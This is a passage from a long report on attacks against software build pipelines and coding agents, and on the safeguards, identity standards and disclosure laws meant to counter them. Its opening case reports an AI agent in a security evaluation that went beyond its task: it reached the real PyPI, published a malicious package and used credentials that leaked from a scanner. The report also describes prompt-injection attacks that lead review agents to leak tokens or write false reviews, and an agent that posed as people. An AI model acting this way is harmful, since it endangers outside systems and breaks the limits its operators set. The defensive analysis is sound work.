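In the Python package case, Anthropic had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agent found setup instructions that told the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. Nobody had misled the agent when it decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it.

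According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The agent therefore reached the real PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then for money to pay for one, and eventually found an email provider that required neither.

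The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 systems outside the test downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which automatically installed new packages and checked them for malware. The scanner exposed working credentials to the package, and the agent used them to enter the company's database.

Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, even though it was meant to check them. The agent didn't know about the company that ran the scanner and didn't have to deceive anyone who worked there.

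Anthropic later corrected its account of the 15 systems. In July, it had identified only one as a security company's scanner, so some of the others might have belonged to ordinary developers. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors who were deliberately testing new packages, which makes the likely harm smaller.

Anthropic's other correction concerned the cause of its incidents. It had first called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend, but it later also blamed the model's biased reasoning and recklessness.

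Part of the evidence came from separate copies of Mythos 5, which were shown each piece of information the agent had received, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, but during the run the agent had clearly said so about only 1% of them. It could recognise the real internet, but usually didn't while it was carrying out its plan.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90% of replays when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old. The original prompt had set no such limit, and Anthropic suggested in July that a clear one would probably have prevented the incident. However, the replays give reason to doubt that the agent would keep following a single instruction throughout a run lasting many hours.

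Anthropic had begun looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed one on 21 July, in which several OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's live systems during a security test. The attack used a dataset that Hugging Face's systems processed automatically, so the weak point was again a program that acted on outside material before a person had examined it.

### Moved version labels at tj-actions and Trivy

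Attackers can exploit this kind of trust without an agent by moving a version label that many workflows rely on. One did this to tj-actions/changed-files, a component that lists the files a proposed change affects. On 14 and 15 March 2025, the attacker pointed the component's labels, from v1 to v45.0.7, at malicious code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025). Workflows that used the labels then wrote their secrets into their logs.

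Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* cites Endor Labs' count of 5,416 projects that referred to the component. Of these, 614 ran it during the attack, and 218, or about 4% of the total, leaked secrets. Some of the others had protected themselves by naming an exact commit, and some ran the component before the attacker moved the labels. GitGuardian counted individual runs instead and found signs of exploitation in 276 of 1,104.

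These figures are unusual because they show both how many projects were exposed and how many suffered harm. Nobody knows how many of the 496 workflows that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable have led to harm. The 4% rate can't be used to estimate this, because it comes from a single two-day attack, while a flawed workflow may stay open to attack for months.

The attack on Trivy in March 2026 did more serious damage. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that staff had replaced credentials after the February breach but missed some. On 19 March, an attacker used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself and to point 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in a pipeline to altered code. The altered component stole credentials and then ran the normal security scan, so users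 saw the result they expected.

Aqua Security says it contained the attack in about three hours, but its own list of affected periods shows that the altered component was dangerous for about twelve hours. The attacker then regained access and published two more malicious versions on 22 March.

One of the victims was the European Commission, which had received a malicious version of Trivy through its normal software updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that an attacker used it to obtain a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. The attacker took 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some messages. The breach may have affected up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service. A criminal group published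 the data on 28 March.

It is unclear whether hackerbot-claw, which may have been an AI, caused the breach at the Commission. Aqua Security treats the February and March attacks on Trivy as stages of one campaign. But Boost Security found that another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked the same Trivy workflow the day before hackerbot-claw did, using a conventional credential-stealing program. Boost Security thinks that program probably captured the token. A Trivy maintainer believed that one attacker was likely behind both accounts.

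Aqua Security linked the March attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP, mostly because the malicious code carried the group's name and resembled its earlier tools. It acknowledged that the name could have been planted to mislead investigators. Neither Aqua Security nor CERT-EU describes an AI agent taking part in the attack. We can therefore learn little from the Commission's loss about what agents can do, but it is good evidence of how much harm misplaced trust in a pipeline can cause.

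### What do the 2026 breach reports say?

A collection of striking cases can't show how common such attacks are. Two large annual reports come closest to showing how often each kind of attack occurs among all breaches. For one, the telecommunications company Verizon analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). For the other, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, drew on more than 500,000 hours of investigations.

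| Finding | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers got in through a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| A third party, such as a supplier, was involved | 48% | – |
| Attackers got in by voice phishing | – | 11% |
| Attackers got in through an earlier compromise | – | 10% |
| Attackers got in with stolen credentials | – | 9% |
| Attackers got in by email phishing | – | 6% |

Verizon's figures come from its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which also reports that breaches involving third parties rose by 60%. The Mandiant figures come from SecurityWeek and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and cover only cases where investigators could tell how the attacker got in.

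Neither set of categories has a separate one for attacks on trust in automation. Verizon's third-party category would include the theft of Drift's tokens and the malicious version of Trivy, but also supplier breaches that had nothing to do with automated requests. A stranger's misuse of a company's own workflow might fall under software flaws or stolen credentials instead, depending on how investigators described it. The 48% is therefore neither an estimate of how common these attacks are nor an upper limit.

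Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of intrusions to human and systemic failures. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the first documented state-sponsored attack carried out by an AI occurred that same year. Both can be true, since one documented case does not show that such attacks are common.

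But both reports describe 2025, and every case here that involves an agent became public in 2026. Verizon points out that its data predate the latest models. The reports are good evidence that agents caused few of the breaches that investigators handled in 2025, but they can't show whether that was still true a year later.

### Why the true number could be higher or lower

Investigators can count only the attacks that somebody notices. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days, but that figure excludes attackers who were never found. Unit 42 (2025) found that the tj-actions attack stemmed from an intrusion that began in November 2024 and went unnoticed for months. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations that its models had broken into, neither had detected the activity.

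Anthropic found those incidents by searching its own records. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January 2026, turned up in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but a company that sells an agent may know far less about what happens on its customers' systems.

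Evidence also disappears. GitHub protected other projects by removing the hackerbot-claw account, but this hid much of what the account had done. Hamsen and colleagues could reconstruct its activity only because the log was still available. When GitGuardian investigated tj-actions, the logs of 256 runs were already gone. Even less evidence would come to light if an agent passed for a human contributor, because nobody would have a reason to look.

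Public cases probably overstate the share of attacks that hit open-source projects, because strangers can inspect such a project's pull requests and often its workflow logs, whereas a company can keep an attack on its private pipeline secret unless the law requires disclosure. The public record also depends on which AI developers search their records and publish what they find, so a developer with no disclosed incidents may have looked less hard.

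The organisations that publish these accounts usually have something to gain. In its article on hackerbot-claw, StepSecurity repeatedly advertises a product that it says would have blocked the attacks, and Boost Security promotes its own tool for finding flawed workflows. Victims, by contrast, have a reason to play incidents down. Cline first told Khan that it had revoked every exposed token, and Anthropic first described its incidents in a way that was more favourable to its models. Both later published less flattering corrections, which makes the revised accounts more credible than the originals.

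The first reports on hackerbot-claw can be partly checked against the surviving log and the victims' own records. The attacker targeted more projects than StepSecurity had listed, but the number of confirmed successes is still four, the lowest of the three totals StepSecurity gave.

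## Which pipeline safeguards work, and what do they cost?

A safeguard can stop an attack on a pipeline when a stranger's request starts a workflow, when the workflow treats the stranger's content as instructions, when a token gives the workflow permission to carry them out, or when a credential or an altered release leaves the pipeline. Many safeguards also remove some of the automation that the maintainers wanted.

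### GitInject's tests of countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues, who built GitInject to attack real workflows, also used it to compare defences against nine attacks delivered by pull request. Four were designed to corrupt the agent's review, four to steal a credential, and one to run up the owner's AI bill. To see how much each defence hindered normal work, they also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing that the documentation was out of date.

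| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Leave no token on the machine after fetching the code | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Those three together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Refuse outsiders | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All four together | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
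| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The component that fetches a project's code normally leaves a copy of the workflow's token on the machine, where a misled agent can find it. A one-line setting prevents this and did not stop any of the five tasks from working, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, whether or not the project uses an agent. The setting did not protect a separate credential, the key used to pay for the Gemini model.

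Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts, because the agent no longer had the commands they required. It did not stop corrupted reviews, in which the agent simply fails to mention a flaw. Removing Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md and similar instruction files, stopped the corrupted reviews that depended on such a file. With all three defences in place, only two attacks worked. One argued for approval in the pull request's text, and the other ran up the bill.

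The perfect scores overstate the protection, because all nine attacks came from outsiders and a rule that refuses outsiders was bound to stop them. Such a rule would not stop a hostile instruction file that a maintainer had already accepted. The last row understates the protection, because the researchers counted a misleading review as a success for the attacker even though the agent could no longer merge the change itself. Preventing the agent from merging is worthwhile if a maintainer reads the code before merging it and doesn't rely on the agent's review.

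Five tasks are too few to estimate how much useful work any of these defences would prevent. A project whose agent mostly needs to run commands could lose far more than one task in five.

### Who may start a workflow

By default, anyone with write access to a project can start its workflows. In June 2026, GitHub released a preview of rules that let administrators decide which people, apps and kinds of event can start workflows across a whole organisation (GitHub, 2026). GitHub applies the rules before a run begins, so they hold even if someone has altered the workflow file. Administrators can test the rules first to see what they would block.

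Such rules stop a stranger from setting off a privileged workflow directly, but they don't help when a trusted maintainer starts an agent that then reads a stranger's text. They also keep outside contributors from getting the automatic tests and reviews that a public project may have set up for them.

A project can instead require a maintainer to approve each outside run. Isbarov and colleagues do not score this safeguard, because it blocks their attacks only when the maintainer withholds approval. An approved run has the same weaknesses as one that needed no approval.

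Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has automatically held runs it considers suspicious in public projects. A collaborator with write access must approve each held run while logged in to the website, which should stop a thief who has only a stolen token. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026), GitHub has not disclosed what it looks for or how often it expects false alarms. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how many attacks the holds stop or how much extra work they give maintainers.

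### What may count as an instruction

Some GitHub workflows run on pull requests with the project's own permissions. GitHub's new default for fetching code keeps an outsider's version of the project out of most of these workflows, including any instruction files it contains for AI agents.

GitHub says the block doesn't cover workflows that start when someone leaves a comment, or scripts that fetch the code some other way. A project can also switch it off, and some have good reason to, such as producing test reports that need a private store of packages. Workflows that use a movable version label received the change automatically in July 2026, but maintainers have to update workflows fixed to an exact version.

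Attackers could once exploit a workflow file that maintainers had fixed on the main branch by aiming a pull request at an old branch that still had the flawed version. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes the fix. Since 8 December 2025, the privileged pull-request trigger has used only the default branch's workflow file.

Filtering out instruction files is harder to maintain. Isbarov and colleagues removed only Markdown files, but Gemini CLI also loads commands from another file format, and Claude's component supports custom tools written as programs. The researchers did not test whether attackers could use these features. Vendors keep adding such files, so a complete list may miss one in the next version. The filter also hides legitimate documentation changes from the agent. A less restrictive method is to load these files from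 the project's own version, as Anthropic's component now does for its list of outside tools.

A developer can also tell the agent to treat everything in an issue or pull request as data, not instructions. Microsoft recommends this as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. Datadog's engineers suggest saving a stranger's text in a separate file for the agent to read, and accepting the agent's answer only if it is on a fixed list. The fixed list is stronger because an ordinary program enforces it. If the calendar project's agent may answer only "bug", "feature" or "documentation", a stranger can cause a wrong label but can't pass a command to the next step. The drawback is that the agent can do nothing except choose from the list.

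### What the token permits

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. It limits what an agent can do if an attacker misleads it, but doesn't stop the attacker from misleading it. Microsoft recommends a version for agents called the Rule of Two, which allows a workflow to have at most two of the following: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

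An agent that sorts and labels strangers' issues should have no access to secrets. This is hard to achieve fully because the workflow normally holds at least the key used to access the agent's model, which is the key Microsoft extracted in its test of Claude Code's component.

Limiting one workflow's permissions is not enough if it can influence a more powerful workflow. Cline's issue-sorting agent had few permissions, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published releases. In June 2026, GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing such shared caches. This closes the route Khan described at Cline without requiring maintainers to redesign their workflows.

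A token's lifetime also matters. GitHub owns npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It cut the default life of new tokens that can publish packages from 30 days to seven, and set a maximum of 90 days where there had been none (*Strengthening npm security*, 2025). In December 2025, npm permanently cancelled its older "classic" tokens and began ending login sessions after two hours (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

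If the attacker took Cline's token in early February, as the signs of tampering suggest, a token valid for seven days would have expired before the unauthorised release on 17 February. However, someone has to keep renewing short-lived tokens.

Some npm tokens bypass two-factor authentication so that a pipeline can use them unattended. Previously, a thief could use such a token to add a maintainer or create more tokens. Under GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), a person must now complete two-factor authentication for those actions.

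Trusted publishing removes the stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the code host gives it a short-lived proof of identity, which the registry accepts in place of a password. A thief who copies the project's stored secrets gets no publishing credential, but an attacker whose code is running inside the workflow can still take the proof and use it immediately.

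### Where the agent may send data

An agent that has read a secret does no harm until the secret gets out, so one safeguard is to limit which outside addresses a pipeline's workflows may contact. GitHub's firewall for this was still a technical preview in July 2026, and it could record outgoing traffic but not yet block it. Blocking would require maintainers to keep a list of permitted addresses and update it whenever the build needed a new one.

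Even a strict list would not prevent every leak. In some of the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues attacked, the agent could not contact outside servers, so the attacks had it post the token in its public review comment. The project can't block those comments without losing the reviews.

GitHub also searches comments and logs for credentials and hides those it recognises. In Microsoft's test, the misled agent altered the key slightly before printing it, and GitHub's scanner didn't detect it. Keeping secrets out of the step where the agent runs is more reliable than scanning its output for them. Hamsen and colleagues publish an example in which the agent chooses a label, and a later step outside the agent's control holds the token that applies it.

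### What provenance and signatures prove

A digital signature on a release shows that someone with a particular key signed the file and that it has not changed since. Provenance is a verifiable record of who or what produced the software, and from which source. The build system signs a statement naming the project, the workflow and the source version. Someone who downloads the calendar program can then check that it came from the calendar project's own release workflow and not from an impostor with a similar name.

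Neither a signature nor a provenance record shows that the software is harmless. If a maintainer accepts a malicious change, the build system will still produce an accurate provenance record for the release that contains it.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). A stranger's pull request had run code in a privileged workflow and left altered files in the shared cache. The release workflow used those files, which let the attackers steal its short-lived proof of identity and publish the packages with it. Every malicious package had a valid provenance record that named the right project, workflow and branch.

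SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for these records, argues that its Level 3 would have prevented the attack. That level requires a build system to stop builds from influencing one another and from accessing signing credentials. npm's built-in records meet only Level 2, which doesn't require this isolation. SLSA has an interest in promoting its own standard, but it concedes that no rule applied to the record can protect a build once an attacker's code is running inside it.

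A simpler warning sign was that both runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure, because the project's own tests had found a problem. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

Three weeks later, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under the name of the software company Red Hat. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they used a compromised maintainer's account to add a false release workflow to temporary branches. The packages had valid provenance, and npm's trusted publishing accepted them. Red Hat had protected its main branch, but the attackers never touched it. A rule that releases must come from the main branch might have stopped them.

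In October 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports that npm had checked a project's name and the workflow's file name but not the project's permanent identity number. Someone could therefore claim an abandoned project's name and publish packages still linked to it. The bot-name flaw in Claude Code's component also came from treating a name as proof of permission. The researchers found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, and npm now cancels such links after 48 hours if nobody has validated them.

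Rebuilding a program gives stronger evidence that its build wasn't tampered with. An independent party builds the program from the same source on separate machines and compares the results, so altered files in the original project's cache would show up as a difference. This requires a second set of machines and a build process that produces identical output each time. It can't reveal malicious code in the source, because both builds would contain it.

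### Holding back a release

Since May 2026, npm has offered staged publishing, in which a pipeline uploads a release but a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. This would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, since the proof of identity would no longer have been enough to publish. But a project has to turn it on, and then can't release software unless a maintainer is available to approve it.

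Other changes protect the people who install packages. npm used to run a package's setup scripts automatically during installation. Version 12, released on 8 July 2026, skips these scripts unless the user has approved them. Attackers can still put malicious code in the program itself, where it runs when someone uses the program. Some legitimate packages need their setup scripts, so npm shows a warning when it skips one and continues the installation.

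In the same month, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, began waiting until a new version is three days old before proposing it. Security fixes are exempt. The unauthorised Cline release and the altered Trivy component were each available for less than three days, so a three-day wait would have outlasted both, but it would not have outlasted the xz backdoor.

People and agents can also install packages without Dependabot. GitHub's package firewall, opened for public testing in October 2026, covers those installs too by checking each request to npm. It can block known malware and brand-new package versions, according to *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Zorz, 2026).

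### Datadog's layers

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, had several of these safeguards in place when hackerbot-claw attacked two of its public projects on 27 February 2026. An automatic reviewer raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request opened. By then, the project's workflow had already tried and failed to run the attacker's code. A second pull request 18 minutes later succeeded because nobody had yet fixed the workflow.

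Early detection therefore didn't keep the attacker out, and limits on permissions did more to contain the damage. The workflow's token could change files because the workflow had to update some of them. But Datadog's organisation-wide rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted who could alter version tags, and stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The attacker only managed to add a new branch containing a harmless change.

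Datadog had also been removing unused secrets from thousands of projects and replacing long-lived personal tokens. Under the new system, a workflow proves its identity when it runs and receives a short-lived GitHub credential that covers only its task. Hamsen and colleagues do not say how much staff time this work took, but a few volunteers would struggle to do as much.

The automatic reviewer uses a language model to read proposed changes. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, reports an accuracy of more than 99.3% on hundreds of pull requests. Accuracy can be high even when the reviewer misses attacks, if most of the changes were harmless. The paper also reports a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed. Almost no harmless change caused an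 alarm, so the reviewer could have missed up to about 13% of the malicious ones.

The false alarm rate fell from over 10% in early prototypes to 0.03%. At Datadog's volume of nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, that is a drop from about 1,000 false alarms a week to about three.

In a later version, a cheap model screens changes and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger model, which can also examine the author's history. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that, on 690 test changes, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86% and false alarms fell from 17 to none. With no false alarms, the one remaining error must have been a malicious change that the system passed. The cheap model is the weak point, because any change it clears never reaches the stronger one.

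Doutre and colleagues also ran the system on whole packages, and it caught 95.5% of the confirmed malicious ones. In May it flagged a malicious update to the node-ipc package within five minutes, and Datadog warned its customers less than 50 minutes later. Checks like this make a three-day wait useful, because somebody has to find the problem before the wait ends. Datadog offers the pull-request reviewer to customers and assembled the test sets itself, so the reviewer's error rates may not hold against attackers who have studied the system.

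### Defaults and options

Many of GitHub's changes between March and July 2026 altered defaults instead of adding options (InfoQ, 2026). Defaults protect even projects whose maintainers never look at the settings, such as those in Wang and colleagues' survey that left reported flaws unfixed.

But a new default can break workflows that depended on the old one, and GitHub has often avoided that risk. Houwing (2026) recalls in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that GitHub made the standard workflow token read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and projects. In 2022 it had added a setting to stop workflows from approving pull requests, but left approval on by default. Datadog had turned approval off, which helped contain hackerbot-claw. Many of the newest protections are still optional for existing organisations.

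The table compares how well the safeguards work against four kinds of attack. Only the entries on misled agents draw on GitInject's tests. The other entries are based on how each safeguard works and on the cases in which it failed.

| Safeguard | Stranger's code runs with the project's authority | Misled agent leaks a credential | Misled agent gives a false review | Attacker publishes a malicious release | Main cost |
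|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted people may start the workflow | Mostly stops | Mostly stops | Mostly stops | Closes some routes | Outsiders get no automatic service |
| A maintainer approves each outside run | Stops if refused | Stops if refused | Stops if refused | Closes some routes | Outside requests wait |
| Privileged workflows refuse a stranger's code | Stops common forms | Partly | Partly | Closes some routes | Some honest workflows break |
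| Remove instruction files | No | Partly | Partly | No | Agent can't review documentation |
| Fewer tools and permissions | Limits damage | Mostly stops | No | Limits damage | Agent can do fewer tasks |
| Limit outgoing connections | Limits leaks | Partly | No | No | Someone maintains a list |
| Short-lived credentials | Limits damage | Limits damage | No | Stops late use of a stolen token | Renewal or new set-up |
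| Provenance and signatures | No | No | No | Exposes impostors only | Users have to check the records |
| Staged publishing | No | No | No | Stops if refused | A person approves every release |
| Wait before installing | No | No | No | Helps if someone finds it in time | Updates arrive later |

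## Can a system find out who or what is making a request?

A rule that only trusted people may start a workflow works only if the pipeline can recognise those people. An account name is weak evidence of who is asking, and a stolen token points to the wrong person. Standards bodies and lawmakers are working on better evidence. Some want to identify an agent and the person it acts for, while others want to show that a requester is human or require AI systems to disclose that they are AI. Proof of which company runs an agent does not show that a human is paying attention.

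### Naming both the user and the agent

If the calendar project's maintainer wants an agent to close old issues, the easiest method is to give it the maintainer's own login. The code host then records everything the agent does as the maintainer's work. Running an agent under a person's own computer account has much the same effect. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that sharing logins with agents has quickly become common. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

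The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, had made a similar case in October 2025 in a paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. They want agents to act under explicit delegation and not to pass as their users. An existing extension to OAuth, called token exchange, can already do this:

1. The maintainer signs in and agrees that the agent may close issues. The authorisation server issues a token that names the maintainer.
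2. The agent proves its own identity to the server with a separate credential.
3. The server checks that the maintainer has authorised this agent, then exchanges the first token for a new one. The new token names the maintainer as the person the request is for and the agent as the party acting.
4. When the agent closes an issue, the code host reads both names. It can record that the agent did it, and can refuse the agent things that it would allow the maintainer.

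If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second can exchange the token again. The new token names the second agent as the current actor and may list the first as an earlier actor. Under the token-exchange standard, a service must base its decision on the user and the current actor, and can use the list of earlier agents only for information. So a code host can't refuse the request just because the first agent is untrusted. NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry more of this context along the chain and reduce the authority at each step. South and colleagues leave long chains of delegation, and agents that serve several users at once, for future work.

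It isn't always clear what an agent's identifier should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, where participants discussed how OAuth has been vague about whether an identifier means a piece of software or one running copy of it. The difference matters if one copy has read a hostile pull request and the others haven't.

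Organisations can already do much of what is needed to identify agents on their own systems. This is harder for public websites. An online shop, for example, has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from its owner. According to NIST, work on linking an agent's login credential to its user's identity is still in its early phases.

NIST's own project is also at an early stage. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, but Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk for November, still described the demonstration as a planned project. Booth and colleagues excluded outside agents from untrusted sources from the first stage. A company can reasonably start with the agents it controls, but those outside agents pose the greatest risk to a public software project.

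### Signing web requests

Websites usually recognise a bot by its network address or by a line of text in which the bot names itself. Anyone can copy the text, and addresses on cloud platforms pass from one customer to another. Web Bot Auth, whose current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), replaces both with a digital signature.

The bot's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address. Whenever the bot requests a page, it signs part of the request with the private key and includes the public key's address, the time the signature was made and the time it expires. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature, and keeps a copy of the key for later requests. If the signature is valid, the site can set a policy for that operator's address, such as an hourly limit on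 page requests.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether they are honest, or whether they have permission for what they are requesting. An operator with a bad reputation can also set up a new address. Meunier and Major accept this limit and write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

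In its simplest form, the signature covers the name of the site but not the page, so anyone who captures one can reuse it anywhere on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they also let operators sign more of the request. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from the address where it is published, but sites will still accept signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public one.

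A missing signature doesn't show who or what sent a request. Most requests are unsigned, and an unsigned request may come from a person, an old search crawler or a hostile agent. Signing can help a site let in the bots it knows, but it can't reveal a bot that doesn't sign.

Even a signed request may not identify the user. Many people can share one company's agent, so a server can identify the intermediary but not the person behind it, according to *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. If one customer of a popular agent abuses a site, the site may have to either tolerate the abuse or block everyone who uses that agent. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID, a code that stands for one account and lets a site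 act against that account alone.

The IETF's Web Bot Auth group published the draft as its own working document on 1 September 2026. It is intended to become a standard but isn't one yet, and this version expires in March 2027. Adoption has begun anyway, with Meta starting to sign some requests from Muse, its personal agent, in about mid-October. Few of Muse's requests carried a signature when Rijo (2026) wrote *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

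### Proving that a requester is human

CAPTCHAs try to detect humans from their behaviour, which works less well as models improve. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued that AI still could not turn up in person or break modern cryptography, and proposed relying on those two limits. A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are.

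An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might look at an identity document, meet the applicant or scan part of their body. It then gives them a credential, which stays on their phone or computer together with a secret.

When a website asks for proof, the device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows it holds a valid credential without showing the credential itself. The device also calculates a pseudonym from the secret and the website's name. Each person has a different pseudonym on every site but always the same one on a given site, so the site can limit them to one account and keep them out after a ban. In the design Adler and colleagues recommend, sites can't connect a person's pseudonyms, even if they compare records with each other and with the issuer.

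The limit of one credential per person makes it hard to run a thousand fake accounts, and the unlinkable pseudonyms keep the credential from being used to track its holder.

Neither property prevents a holder from lending the credential to an agent. The website would receive a valid proof and could not detect that software had requested it. The proof therefore shows that some person stands behind the account, but not that a person wrote the message or approved the action. Adler and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, because people could use the credential to vouch for an honest assistant. Lending also carries some risk, since a site that bans the agent also bans the lender's pseudonym. But a person who doesn't want to use that site loses nothing by selling access to someone who does.

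The best-known system of this general kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which photographs people's irises with a purpose-built device. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it, and *Personhood credentials* also had two OpenAI employees among its lead authors. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that World had collected biometric data there unlawfully and ordered it to delete the data. The court objected to how the company had enrolled people, including its offer of cryptocurrency in return for a scan. The cryptography had not failed, and every issuer will need a way to get large numbers of people to enrol.

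### Laws that make AI systems declare themselves

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems meant to deal directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. A late amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that it did not postpone the transparency duties in the same way. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content did get a short transition, and the law firm Cobalt says systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL.

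American states have passed narrower laws. *Chatbot laws*, by Eichen and Leong, lists eleven states with laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. The list omits Maine and New Jersey, which have more general disclosure rules, so the total depends on which laws are included. The table compares some of the main laws, using summaries from DLA Piper (2026), Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) and National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

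| Law | Who has to disclose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI systems meant to deal directly with people | No duty where the AI is obvious |
| California's bot law (2019) | Anyone using a bot in a commercial transaction | Only if they intend to mislead people about what it is |
| New Jersey's bot law | Anyone using a bot to sell or advertise | Only merchandise and real estate |
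| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Businesses using a chatbot with consumers | Only if a reasonable consumer might take it for a person |
| California's SB 243 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Companions only |
| Washington's law (from January 2027) | Providers of AI companions | Excludes tools used only for customer service or productivity |

California's SB 243 also lets people sue, according to National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026). An honest company therefore has good reason to comply even if regulators are slow to act.

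A hostile operator has far less reason to disclose that it is using an AI. Someone running a romance scam is already committing a more serious offence than failing to disclose, and disclosure would ruin the scam. The victim usually doesn't know the operator's name or country, which makes it hard for regulators to act or for anyone to sue. California's 2019 law requires disclosure only from people who intend to deceive, who are the least likely to provide it. Prosecutors may still find the law useful after the fact.

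The laws also protect people, mostly consumers, rather than machines. When an agent opens a pull request that triggers a workflow, there may be no person in the exchange to inform.

### Would any of this have changed the outcome?

Nobody has tested these measures against the cases on record, so the entries below are judgements based on how each measure works.

| Case | Agent credentials or signed requests | Personhood credentials | Disclosure laws |
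|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that posed as people at myNetwork | Probably not | Probably, if GitHub had required them | Probably not |
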